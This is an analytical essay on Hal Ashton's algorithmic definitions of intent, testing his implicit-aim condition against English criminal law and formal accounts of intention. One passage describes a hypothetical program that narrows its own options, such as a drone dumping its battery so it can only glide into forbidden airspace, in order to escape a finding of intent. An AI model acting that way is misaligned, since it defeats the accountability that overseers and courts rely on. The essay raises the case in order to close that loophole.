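# Unavoidable outcomes and intent: whether an agent can intend a result it could not have avoided

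## Intent, foresight and the evidence of choice

An agent intends a result when it sets out to bring the result about, or at least does so knowingly. Criminal courts use intent to tell murder from manslaughter, philosophers study it as part of the theory of action, and some computer scientists now ask whether a program can have it. It is less clear whether an agent can intend a result it could not have prevented. For example, if a patient will die tonight whatever the doctor does, can the doctor still intend the death?

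One answer comes from a preprint by Hal Ashton of University College London, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which is about software that learns its own behaviour. Ashton borrows the term "hard AI crime" from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch. It refers to a program doing something, without instruction from its owner or programmer, that would be a crime if a human did it with a guilty mind. Nobody may be criminally responsible for the resulting harm. Ashton thinks a workable definition of intent would help developers build programs that never intend a crime. He also thinks it would let courts use a program's intent as evidence about its owner, who would then find it harder to plead ignorance. He takes his definitions from criminal law, mostly English, rather than from psychology or ethics, because he thinks a definition close to the one judges use gives programmers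 better protection in court.

### Ends, means and side effects

A result is a state of the world that may follow from an action, such as the death of a named person by midnight or the destruction of an aircraft. An agent directly intends a result when it acts in order to bring that result about. LexisNexis' *State of mind*, a summary for practising lawyers, notes that no English statute defines intention. English judges have often preferred to leave the word to the jury's good sense. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adapt, defines "intentionally" as "purposely", and a person acts purposely with respect to a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it.

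Having something as one's object is different from liking it. The standard example, which Ashton takes from the jurist Glanville Williams, is a patient who goes to the dentist to be free of toothache, knowing that the dentist will have to pull her rotten tooth and that it will hurt. She directly intends her end, which is freedom from toothache. She may dread the extraction, but she directly intends that too, because she chooses it as the means to her end. Ashton describes her as obliquely intending the pain, because she knows it is coming but it does nothing for the cure, and she would gladly have the same cure without it.

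English courts have been strict about whether people intend the means they use. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. His ultimate purpose was arguably a public service, but his scheme required corrupting an official, and the court found that he had intended to do so. Under Ashton's similar rule, an agent that intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate result that its actions must first cause for the final one to occur.

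Oblique intent concerns results that an agent does not aim for but knows are virtually certain to follow from the act. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths add nothing to his claim, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. In law, he cannot defend himself against a murder charge by saying that he only wanted the money.

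In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords settled how much foresight a jury in England needs to find the intent for murder. A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. But English law counts a killing as murder if the killer intended really serious injury, so the jury still had to decide whether he had intended that. The trial judge told the jury it could find intent if the father had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this was too wide because it blurred the line between intention and recklessness, which is the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. Where the defendant did not want to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find intention only if it is sure that one of these was "a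 virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" as a result of what he did, and that he appreciated this. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter.

It remains a little unclear in English law whether foresight of that strength is intent or only very good evidence of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Under the direction itself, however, the jury may not find intent without such foresight, but need not find it when the foresight is present. The point came up again in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), which the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, has summarised. The victim, who according to one defendant had said that he could not swim, went off a bridge into a wide river and drowned. The Court of Appeal remarked that Lord Lane, who first drafted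 the virtual-certainty wording, had thought of it as a rule of evidence. The American *Model Penal Code* avoids the difficulty by using a separate word. A person who is aware that a result is "practically certain" to follow from his conduct acts "knowingly", which the Code distinguishes from acting purposely.

### How likely, and by whose estimate

Direct intent has no such threshold. Ashton takes an example from Alexander and Kessler in which an assassin fires at a man from very far away, knowing that he will probably miss, and hits him. Ashton holds that the assassin directly intended to shoot the man, because otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. English textbooks agree. In a model answer that Oxford University Press publishes for law students, a man has a plan to kill a woman that he thinks is unlikely to work, and she dies of an allergic reaction after brushing her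 teeth. According to the answer, he intended to kill her despite his low expectations.

Probability therefore matters in different ways for the two kinds of intent. The assassin intends to kill even if his chance of success is slim, but the bomber, who does not aim to kill anyone, can be found to intend a death only if he foresees it as virtually certain. Without that foresight, he is usually only reckless. Two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto the road below, killing the driver of a taxi that was taking another miner to work. They said that they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner, and the Court of Appeal quashed their murder convictions because the judge's directions on foresight had been defective. Lord Steyn accepted in *Woollin* that some terrorists might escape a murder conviction under his test, because one who plants a bomb and gives a warning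 may not foresee as virtually certain that it will kill a member of the bomb disposal team.

Oblique intent is harder to assess when the agent's plan may well fail. Suppose the insurance bomber's device explodes with probability *p*, well below 1. When he plants it, he believes the passengers' deaths are far from certain, so he would not obliquely intend them under a test that considered only the probability of death given his action. Ashton adds another route to oblique intent, modelled on a Law Commission draft of 1993. An agent also obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain to occur *should the intended result come about*. Given an explosion, the probability of death is 1, so the bomber obliquely intends the deaths however unreliable his device is. This seems right, since it would be odd for poor workmanship to make a murderous plan merely careless.

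All these probabilities are the agent's own estimates. English law departed from that principle for a few years. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver with stolen goods in his car had sped off with a policeman clinging to the side. The policeman fell under another car and died. The House of Lords held that the law should treat the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Lawyers disliked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under that section, a court need not infer that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. The court must decide from all the evidence what he actually intended or foresaw.

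An agent's mistaken beliefs can also count against him. If undercover police sell the bomber a fake bomb, it cannot explode, but he believes it might and acts on that belief. He has the same intent as before, and the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 allows an English court to convict him of an attempt. A person can therefore intend an impossible result, provided that he thinks it is possible. A program's own estimate of the chance might be easier to establish than a person's, since Ashton expects that investigators can inspect the program's workings. He concedes that some learning algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting the results, in which case there may be no estimate to find.

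### Cause, intent and blame

Whether someone intended a death is a different question from whether he caused it or is to blame for it. The facts of *R v Moloney* (1985), a House of Lords case, show the difference unusually clearly. A soldier of 22, home on leave and very drunk after a family party, argued with his stepfather about who could load a shotgun faster. His stepfather told him to fetch two guns so they could race. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did. The shot, fired from about six feet away, killed his stepfather instantly. He told the police, "I didn't aim the gun. I just pulled the trigger and he was dead."

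Nobody disputed that the defendant had caused his stepfather's death. He offered to plead guilty to manslaughter and never contested his guilt of that offence. The court had to consider whether he realised, as he fired, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech, said that if the defendant did realise this, the inference that he intended to kill was inescapable, and his undoubted love for his stepfather could not rebut it. If it never crossed his mind, he had been extremely reckless but had not intended to kill. The Lords substituted a verdict of manslaughter.

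Intent can also exist without causation or wrongdoing. A bomber whose device fails to go off intends an explosion but causes none. A dentist's patient who has a tooth removed intends to lose it and causes that loss, but does nothing wrong. Ashton sees a strong overlap between his account of direct intent and the usual account of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an outcome if she could have acted otherwise, her action caused the outcome, and she knew enough about what she was doing. He also notes that responsibility is for an outcome that has happened, whereas an agent can intend one that never does. So if a man would have died anyway, one might doubt that the person who acted caused his death, or think that person less to blame for it, but neither doubt is in itself a reason to deny that the person intended it.

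### What a choice can show

Courts have no direct access to anyone's aims. As the trial judge told the jury in *Moloney*, they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside; they had to go by what the defendant did, what he said and the circumstances. Lord Bridge illustrated the inference with a man at a London airport who boards a plane that he knows to be going to Manchester. Manchester may be the last place he wants to be, and he may be boarding only to escape pursuit. By boarding, in Lord Bridge's view, he conclusively shows that he intends to go there. (Strictly, if escape is all he is after, his arrival in Manchester looks more like a side effect than an end, and the intent in question is oblique. Judges do not always draw the distinction when they infer intent from conduct.)

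The inference from boarding assumes that the man could have stayed off the plane, which Lord Bridge had no need to mention. If guards stood ready to carry him aboard, walking up the steps would show that he preferred walking to being carried. It would show nothing about his attitude to Manchester, where he would arrive either way. A choice is evidence of someone's attitude to a result only when the options differ in how likely they make it.

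Ashton builds this thought into his definition. In his example, someone of sound mind picks up a gun, knowing that it is loaded, aims it at another person's head and fires. Courts would not believe the shooter's denial of aiming to harm the victim, and Ashton wants his definition to reflect what courts do. So where an agent's aim is not otherwise plain, he counts its choice of action as sufficient evidence of aim, provided the agent had another available action, such as putting the gun down, that was less likely by its own estimate to bring the result about.

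He writes that this less-likely-alternative condition "prevents an Agent from intending a result that is unavoidable", as when a child will probably die whether thrown from a burning building or left inside. A result is unavoidable here when it is equally likely whichever available action the agent takes. The extreme case is a result that is certain under every option.

The condition is hard to fault as a rule about evidence, because picking one option cannot reveal a wish for a death when every option makes that death equally likely. But Ashton's remark is about what an agent can *intend*, and having an aim is different from showing evidence of it. A person might choose an action for the sake of a death that was coming anyway, and might admit it afterwards. The question is whether unavoidability rules out the intent itself or only removes one way for others to discover it.

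## How the less-likely-alternative condition works

The less-likely-alternative condition is half of one part of Ashton's definition of direct intent. It can rule out only cases that the other half allows.

### Four requirements

Suppose an agent performs an action *a*, and *x* is some result, such as a child's death. According to Ashton, the agent directly intends *x* if it meets four requirements:

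1. Free agency: there were other actions that the agent could have chosen instead of *a*.
2. Knowledge: the agent is capable of observing or inferring *x*.
3. Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own estimate, *a* can cause *x*.
4. Aim: either the agent aims at or desires *x* (explicit aim), or there were other actions that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause *x* (implicit aim).

The knowledge requirement means that an agent can only intend things it can detect. A robot mower whose sensors cannot tell a hedgehog from a clump of grass cannot directly intend to kill hedgehogs, even if it kills many of them. Foreseeable causality is easy to satisfy because *a* only has to be capable of causing *x*, as it is when the assassin fires from very far away.

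Ashton writes the definition twice, in the present tense for the moment of action and in the past tense for a court looking back. He wants the two to agree so that a court does not find an intent that did not exist at the time. He describes them as identical apart from tense, but the present-tense version has "if" where the past-tense version has "iff" (if and only if). This difference matters for unavoidable results because a definition with "if" only lists what is enough for intent, so an agent who fails it may still have intent. Ashton therefore needs the "iff" version to support his claim that agents cannot intend certain results.

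### Implicit aim as a formula

Let *P*(*x* | *a*) stand for the probability that the agent gives to *x* if it performs *a*. Implicit aim is present when

*P*(*x* | *a′*) < *P*(*x* | *a*) for at least one available action *a′*.

For example, a surgeon is choosing between two operations. She thinks the patient has a 10% chance of dying in the first, a 20% chance of dying in the second and a 90% chance of dying if she does not operate. If she performs the first, she has no option that is less likely to kill him, so her choice shows no implicit aim. If she performs the second, her choice does show implicit aim, because she had a safer option. Under the formula, she then directly intends his death, even if she chose the second operation because it was more likely to save his speech.

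Implicit aim is therefore absent whenever the agent picks the option with the lowest probability of *x*, or one tied for lowest. An unavoidable result is the special case where all the options tie. The formula also excludes results that the agent could have made much more likely but did not, such as the patient's death in the first operation.

When intent is established through this condition, two of the other requirements are almost redundant. If another action was less likely to produce *x*, the agent had an alternative and therefore had free agency. The probability of *x* under *a* must also have been above zero, which is roughly what foreseeable causality requires. The remaining rule is that an agent directly intends any result it can recognise, unless it chose the option least likely to produce that result.

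### The burning building

Ashton discusses two fires without giving numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. In the first, a parent is trapped with a child near the top of a tall building. The parent thinks the child has a 95% chance of dying from the fall if thrown out of the window, and the same chance of dying from the fumes if left inside. In the second, the building is lower. The child has a 60% chance of dying from the fall if thrown out, and will certainly die if left inside.

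| Building | Parent's choice | Chance of death | Chance under the other option | Implicit aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | Throw | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| Tall | Leave | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| Lower | Throw | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| Lower | Leave | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |

In the tall building, neither choice shows that the parent was aiming at the child's death. In the lower building, throwing the child is the safest thing the parent can do, so it does not show that aim either, even though the child will probably still die. Leaving the child does show it, and Ashton concludes that the agent would have to throw the child. This makes sense as a rule for software. A program that must never intend a death would have one permissible action in the lower building and two in the tall building, where the rule would not help it choose between them.

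Ashton's wording, "less likely to cause", raises the question of whether leaving a child in a fire causes its death. He assumes that it can, and adds in a footnote that the agent must have a legal duty of care towards the child, because otherwise a failure to act cannot be murder. But that duty affects whether the death is a crime and is no evidence of what the parent was aiming at. A passing stranger who left the child behind could also meet the four requirements.

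The verdict on leaving the child is also much too harsh for some parents. Suppose the parent in the lower building freezes in fear and does nothing until the firefighters arrive, by which time the child is dead. The parent knew that the child might survive the fall, so a less dangerous action was available and implicit aim is present. By the definition, this parent directly intended the child's death, unless fear left the parent literally unable to move, in which case free agency fails. But a parent who could have thrown the child and could not bear to still meets the definition, and it seems wrong to say that this parent was trying to kill anyone.

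The tall building example has a different problem, because the two probabilities have to be exactly equal. Ashton writes only that the child would most likely die either way. Suppose the parent puts the chance of death at 96% for the fall and 95% for the fumes. The formula has no margin, so that one-point difference means throwing the child shows aim and counts as a directly intended killing. People rarely estimate risks so finely, but a program might calculate them to several decimal places, and it would then seldom find two options exactly equal. For the agents Ashton has in mind, the exemption for unavoidable results would hardly ever apply unless someone added a tolerance to the formula.

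### One option, or several with the same result

A result can be inevitable because the agent has only one possible action, or because it has several that all lead to the same result. Ashton treats these cases differently. He lists the freedom to choose an action among the features he thinks any definition of intent should have, and writes that without it "volitional intent does not naturally exist".

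Suppose the window in the tall building is barred and the parent can only wait. Free agency fails, so the parent does not directly intend the child's death by either route, even if they hope for it. If the window is open, the parent can choose between throwing and waiting, which satisfies free agency. If death is equally likely either way, only implicit aim fails. A parent at the open window who hopes for the death may therefore directly intend it, even though the child's chances are the same as when the window is barred.

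Free agency is a weak requirement in practice, because any alternative action satisfies it. Even behind the bars, the parent could probably shout for help or cover the child's face with a wet cloth. If such actions count, the parent has free agency whether or not those actions would help the child.

Ashton worries that a program might exploit the requirement by deliberately narrowing its future choices to a single action, so that it no longer meets the definition when it acts. Suppose a delivery drone dumps its battery in mid-air and can then only glide through airspace it is forbidden to enter. While it glides, it has no alternative and so no direct intent. Ashton raises this worry when he defines ulterior intent, which is an intent now to do something later. But that definition alone does not cover the drone, because it requires the drone to intend the result at the later time, when it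 has only one option left.

The drone's earlier action does meet the condition. When the drone dumped the battery, it could have kept it, which would have made entering the forbidden airspace less likely, so implicit aim is present at that moment. The same applies to someone who makes a result unavoidable before facing the choice. If the parent in the tall building had earlier set the fire and blocked the stairs, the equal probabilities at the window would excuse only what the parent did there.

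### Why wanting the result is enough

Ashton joins explicit and implicit aim with "or". An agent that fails one can still satisfy the other.

Suppose the parent in the tall building has insured the child's life and throws the child out of the window to collect the money. The parent meets the first three requirements, having been able to leave the child inside, knowing what death is, and expecting the fall to cause it. The parent also wants the death, which is explicit aim, and so directly intends it even though it was unavoidable. The child was just as likely to die inside, but that comparison matters only for implicit aim.

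Ashton's claim that his condition prevents this is therefore true only for implicit aim. It would be true for direct intent in general if he had written "and" instead of "or". But then anyone who wanted a death would also lack direct intent if the best way to cause it happened to be the least dangerous option available. For example, the insuring parent in the lower building, who throws the child hoping for the 60% chance of death, would have no direct intent to kill.

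Ashton might also defend the general claim by appealing to causation. He lists a causal link among the features of a good definition, and gives the example of a football spectator, who cannot intend a result on the pitch unless he believes that something he can do would affect it. However badly the spectator wants his team to win, he does not intend the win if nothing he does from his seat changes its chances. So it might seem that nobody can intend a result that is equally likely whatever they do.

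But the spectator fails the causal requirement, since his wishing does nothing to produce the goals, whereas the fall would kill the child. Treating the two cases alike would require the lawyers' "but-for" test, under which an action causes a result only if the result would not otherwise have happened. On that test, if the child is certain to die either way, the throw does not cause its death. Foreseeable causality then fails, and even the parent who wants the money has no direct intent to kill. Ashton mentions but-for tests along with several rival accounts of causation and deliberately commits himself to none, so his definition does not settle whether this parent has that intent. Still, he explains the tall building case by the lack of a less likely alternative, which he would hardly need to do if he thought the throw could not cause the death.

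The explicit route may be too easy to satisfy. Ashton writes "aims or desires", although he had concluded from his survey of the law that a directly intended result must be aimed for but need not be desired. A parent might resent the child and be relieved if it died, but still throw it from the lower building because that gives it the best chance of surviving. This parent desires the death in some sense but does not act to bring it about. If desire alone is enough, the parent directly intends the death that he or she is trying to prevent. It would be better to drop "or desires" and ask what the agent was acting to achieve.

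Oblique intent also covers unavoidable results, because Ashton does not attach the less-likely-alternative condition to it. Suppose the child in the tall building has a 99.9% chance of dying whatever the parent does, and the parent throws the child to try to save it. Death is almost certain to follow from the throw, so the parent obliquely intends it, even though it was unavoidable and the parent's aim was to prevent it. Ashton reports that the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, from whom he takes the burning building example, wanted an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result, but Ashton left it out of the preprint's definition.

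### Too many intentions

Ashton asks whether implicit aim is too strong and answers that it reflects "what courts actually do". This is fair for his example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, where the harm was nearly certain and the alternative was to do nothing. But the formula requires only that some other action was less likely to cause the harm, and this is true of almost every risk that anyone takes.

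Ashton remarks that a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage, so its developers would have to balance avoiding harm against the car's task. Suppose driving to the shops carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, and staying in the garage carries none. The car has a less dangerous alternative, so if it leaves, it has an implicit aim to kill a pedestrian. A developer can tell the car to accept that risk, but under the definition the car will still directly intend the death, because the definition doesn't include the purpose of the journey.

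The same reasoning removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent. Ashton notes that the insurance bomber could have left the bomb at home, which makes implicit aim "trivially satisfied" for the destruction of the plane. It is also trivially satisfied for the deaths of the passengers, who would have been safer too if he had left it at home. Yet Ashton classifies those deaths as obliquely intended. Similarly, the dentist's patient could have stayed away, which by her own estimate might well have hurt less that afternoon, so on this reasoning she would directly intend the pain.

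The condition also erases the distinction between recklessness and intention. The father in *Woollin* could have put his baby down gently, which was less likely to cause serious injury than throwing him. Under Ashton's formula, he therefore directly intended serious injury. The House of Lords would have had no reason to ask whether he foresaw it as a virtual certainty, because implicit aim requires no minimum probability.

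Ashton probably did not want these results. He introduces implicit aim for cases in which it is unclear whether the agent aims at the result, and he may have expected people to use it with that in mind. He also requires an agent to have plans and aims of some kind before any of his definitions apply to it. This helps with a learning program that is still picking actions at random to find out what they do. Such a program will often miss the safest option, and under the formula it would then count as having aims that it does not have. But the self-driving car and the father in *Woollin* have plans and aims, so this requirement does not change the results for them.

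Ashton's own comparison with moral responsibility suggests what went wrong. He cites Sander Beckers's condition that an agent can be responsible for an outcome if its choice did not minimise the probability of its being responsible for that outcome, and he finds this in line with implicit aim. It is quite plausible as a condition for blame, since people blame others for running avoidable risks. But someone can run an avoidable risk of a death without acting in order to bring the death about.

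Implicit aim makes two separable claims. The first is that if no available action was less likely to cause the result, the choice of action is no evidence of aim. The second is that if some available action was less likely to cause the result, the choice is sufficient evidence of aim. All the unwanted intentions follow from the second claim. The argument about unavoidable results depends only on the first, which these objections don't refute.

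### Before and after the 2021 preprint

The condition appears in only one of three successive versions of Ashton's definition. Under the earliest, from *Definitions of intent for AI derived from common law* (Ashton, 2020), an agent directly intends a result when it chooses an action that can foreseeably cause that result and it desires or aims at the result. Ashton proposed to find a program's desires in its value function, which assigns each situation a number based on the expected reward from that point on.

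Ashton's example is a delivery drone in a city laid out as a three-by-three grid of squares. The drone starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the top-right corner, but it may not fly over the centre. It loses one point for each straight move and about 1.4 for each diagonal one. At the starting square, it values the squares above and to the right at −2.4 each and the forbidden centre at −1.4, because the centre is closer to its destination. It flies to the centre. Since it caused itself to be there and valued that square above the other two within reach, Ashton concludes that it directly intended to enter the forbidden zone.

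In a second version of the example, the drone plans to fly round the centre, but a gust of wind blows it in. Its value function shows that it expected to lose 3.4 points by taking the detour, rather than 2.8 by taking the direct route. It steered upwards and entered the zone only because of the wind, so it did not intend to enter.

The 2020 test has no less-likely-alternative condition. If the forbidden zone covered all three squares next to the start, the drone would enter it whichever way it flew, but it would still value the centre square above the other two. Applied mechanically, the test would find that the drone directly intended to enter the zone, although its values show only which part of the zone it preferred. The test also does not require free agency. Ashton assumed for simplicity that programs are free to choose their actions, and noted that the law does not always excuse people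 who had no choice.

Ashton submitted the preprint on 8 June 2021, less than eight months after the date on the earlier paper. By then he had made free choice a requirement and added knowledge and implicit aim. In the revised version he published in a journal in 2022, he kept free agency, knowledge and foreseeable causality but reduced the fourth part to a single line requiring that the agent aim at or desire the result. The definition no longer included implicit aim or the comparison of the tall building with the lower one. A later passage still refers to "the implicit aim clause" as though it were in the article, which suggests that Ashton cut the clause during revision. For cases where a program's aims are hard to determine, he proposed instead testing whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not have produced the result.

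In the 2022 article, Ashton still uses the example of the father who throws his child from a burning house, but only when discussing oblique intent. There he adopts the exception he had earlier left out, under which an agent does not obliquely intend a result if it directly intends the opposite. His new example is a robot surgeon operating on a patient who will almost certainly die in surgery and will certainly die without it. When the patient dies, the robot has not obliquely intended the death, because it was operating to save the patient's life.

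The exception depends on the surgeon's purpose, so it would not cover a robot that operated in order to kill. If that robot could have declined to operate, it would meet all four requirements of the 2022 definition and would directly intend a death that would have happened anyway.

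## What must be specified first: the result, the options and the estimate

The less-likely-alternative condition is still plausible as a rule about evidence, but to apply it we must first decide what counts as the result, what else the agent could have done, and whose probabilities to use. Each decision can make an otherwise unavoidable result count as avoidable.

### Which death, and by when

Suppose a tram's brakes fail and the driver can only choose between two tracks. A is standing on the left track and B on the right, and the tram will kill whichever of them it reaches. Someone's death is therefore unavoidable, but the driver can avoid A's death by going right.

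The driver goes left. If the result is "someone dies", she shows no implicit aim. If the result is "A dies", she had an option that made it less likely, so she directly intends A's death under Ashton's definition. If she had gone right to spare A, she would have directly intended B's death. So she directly intends a death whichever way she goes, even if both options horrify her and she decides by tossing a coin. The burning building case does not raise this problem, because only one child is in danger.

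It is better to specify who dies than to count only "someone dies" as the result. Suppose the driver has hated A for years. Her choice of the left track is then some evidence that she wanted A dead, and a court would want to hear it. If the result is only "someone dies", that evidence is lost, because someone is certain to die on either track. A choice between victims is still weak evidence. The problem arises because Ashton treats the existence of a less likely alternative as *sufficient* evidence.

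The result must be specified with the same care when there are several victims. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives an example with six people in danger. If an agent does not pull a lever, all six die. If he pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner blame an agent who does not pull the lever to some degree for the sixth death, but not for the other five. Implicit aim gives a matching verdict if we treat each death as a separate result. If the result is "all six die", however, pulling the lever would have cut its probability from 1 to 0.2, so the agent shows an implicit aim at the deaths of all six, including the five he could not have saved.

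The result also needs a date. Everyone dies eventually, so "V dies" has a probability of 1 whatever anyone does, and without a date no killer would show implicit aim. Suppose a patient will die of cancer within the month and a doctor gives her a fatal injection tonight. She would have died by the end of the month anyway, but the doctor could have avoided her death by midnight.

A very early date causes the opposite problem. In the tall building, the fall would kill the child in seconds, while the fumes might take ten minutes. The child is equally likely to be dead within the hour either way, but it has a 95% chance of being dead within one minute if the parent throws it and almost no chance of that if the parent leaves it inside. The parent who throws it therefore shows an implicit aim at its death within a minute. Two fatal options rarely kill at exactly the same moment, so if any date is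 allowed, almost every dilemma of this kind contains an avoidable death.

Ashton's definition does not specify which date to use. With a sensible date, differences that mean nothing to the victim, such as ten minutes of unconsciousness, would not count, but a last month with her family would. Choosing that date requires a judgement about what is worth having, and we cannot derive that judgement from the agent's probabilities.

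The manner of death raises the same difficulty. The child can only die from a fall if the parent throws it, so throwing shows an implicit aim at death *from a fall*. If two options differ in their likely results, each makes something more likely than the other does, because making a result less likely makes its absence more likely. The agent therefore always shows implicit aim under some description. The condition is only useful once someone has listed the results that matter. Criminal law provides such a list for people, and a developer would have to write one for a program.

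### Results that come together

Even when a result is specified by name and date, the agent may be aiming at it, or it may only accompany what the agent is aiming at. The insurance bomber example shows why the less-likely-alternative condition cannot distinguish the two. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, a companion to his preprint, Ashton (2021) gives the bomber a choice between planting the bomb and going shopping. In one version, the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding. If it explodes, it is certain that the insurer will pay and that everyone on board will die.

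| Result | Chance if he plants the bomb | Chance if he goes shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The plane explodes | 0.015 | 0 |
| The insurer pays | 0.015 | 0 |
| The passengers die | 0.015 | 0 |

The three rows are identical, so a rule based only on these probabilities cannot distinguish the deaths, which Ashton treats as obliquely intended, from the other two results. The bomber's reason for planting the bomb separates them. In the companion paper, the payment is worth 100 points to him, an afternoon's shopping is worth one point, and the deaths have a negative value. Ashton tries two rival definitions that take these values into account, and the bomber does not directly intend to kill under either.

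The companion paper also stipulates that nobody can intend the same result both directly and obliquely. Combining this rule with implicit aim would oddly exclude the insurance bomber, the standard example of oblique intent, because the passengers' deaths would become directly intended. The only side effects still obliquely intended would be those the agent had no way of making less likely, such as a child's almost certain death when a desperate parent throws it from the tall building to try to save it.

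Sometimes two results are one fact under two descriptions. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, discuss a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He accepts the treatment. They think he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although he knows that each description is true exactly when the other is.

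Implicit aim gives the right answer in this case if the result is the loss of the teeth, because the patient chose the option that made the loss less likely. But if the result is "he has a 50% chance of losing his teeth", he shows an implicit aim at it, even though he chose treatment to reduce his risk. Refusing treatment would have made the loss certain, so he was more likely to face a 50% chance by accepting treatment than by refusing it.

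Khaitovich and Özgün explain the difference by a "control constraint", under which people can intend only what they believe they control. The patient controls whether the risk falls, but he cannot remove the half that remains. Whether the constraint supports Ashton's claim about unavoidable results depends on what control is. Khaitovich and Özgün mention an older view, on which someone controls a result if their actions can force it to happen, and a newer one, on which their actions must also be central to explaining why it happens. A parent who throws a child from the tall building for the insurance money could have control in both senses if the fall were certain to kill, because the throw would force the death and explain it, even though the fumes would have killed the child anyway. The constraint rules out intending the death only if control also requires the power to prevent it.

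The result must be described carefully even when an agent's reasons are taken into account. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that their definition gives different answers for this variant depending on how the result is described. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate results, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If "the man dies" is the only result, and his death stops the trolley, the person intends the death. They suggest that the second description suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

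### What else the agent could have done

A robber puts a gun to a bank clerk's head and tells her to open the safe, which only she can do, and she opens it. If opening it was her only option, she fails Ashton's free agency requirement and does not directly intend the bank's loss. But she could have refused and let the robber shoot her, and the money would have stayed in the safe. If refusing counts as an option, she shows an implicit aim at the loss.

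Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar choice. Under their definition, an agent intends an action only if at least two actions were possible and the agent expected none of the others to be better. This explains why people with epilepsy do not intend their seizures. In the gun case, they accept that whether the victim intends her action depends on whether her death counts as an option. This is tolerable for actions but less so for results, since the clerk meant to open the safe to stay alive and was not trying to make the bank poorer.

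Ashton's condition is especially sensitive to the list of options, because one alternative that makes the result less likely is enough to establish an implicit aim. Adding an option can therefore create an implicit aim but never remove one. Suppose the parent in the tall building could also jump while holding the child and break its fall. The parent would die, but the child's chance of dying would drop from 95% to 70%. Both throwing the child and leaving it inside would then show an implicit aim at its death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man called Bob who could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Their measure of blame makes allowance for how much the agent would lose by choosing the alternative. The test for implicit aim includes no such allowance, so by that test Bob directly intends Tom's death if he chooses to live.

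Ashton notes that he has assumed a list of separate actions, although a program might choose from a continuous range. A car, for example, can travel at 30 miles per hour, 29.9, or any speed in between. If every reduction in speed makes a fatal accident slightly less likely, driving at any speed above the car's minimum shows an implicit aim at a death.

One way to control this is to compare the agent's action only with a chosen few alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a reference set. Their main example is a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay. The first will impress his girlfriend and the second will please his parents. They assign these values:

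| Option | Pay | Girlfriend impressed | Parents pleased | Burden of working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
| Second job | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| No job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He takes the first job. To find out what he intended by taking it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of results that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative at least as attractive. Suppose the alternative is not working. If only the pay were guaranteed, not working would be worth 5, and if only impressing his girlfriend were guaranteed, it would be worth 3, so the job, at 7, would still be better. If both were guaranteed, not working would be worth 8, and he would have no reason to take the job. He therefore intended both results.

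Now suppose the alternative is the second job. If his girlfriend would be impressed anyway, the second job would be worth 9 and he would prefer it. Guaranteeing the pay would not change his choice, because both jobs pay the same. So he intended only to impress his girlfriend, and we can't tell from his choice between the jobs whether he wanted the pay.

Under Ashton's condition, too, the pay is unavoidable if the two jobs are the only options and avoidable if not working is also an option. Whether a result is avoidable can therefore depend on which options are included, even when nothing about the man changes.

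Whether a death was avoidable can likewise depend on the reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, this makes no difference to Tom and Jim. But if the reference set includes the option of saving them, their deaths were avoidable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice, so that they can say he intended to spare his shoes. That gives a sensible answer about the shoes, but it would be strange if a change in public opinion about whom to rescue could change what the agent was aiming at.

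Some philosophers think that intention itself involves this kind of comparison. Peet (2023) claims in *Contrastive Intentions* that intention relates an agent to an action and an alternative, so a person intends to do one thing rather than another. Peet points out that saying this can sound right even when it sounds wrong to say that the person intends the thing at all. On this view, the tram driver could intend to go left rather than right even if it made no sense to ask simply whether she intended to go left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* describes a similar view about reasons. If your guests are vegetarian, that is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not a reason to make it rather than mushroom risotto.

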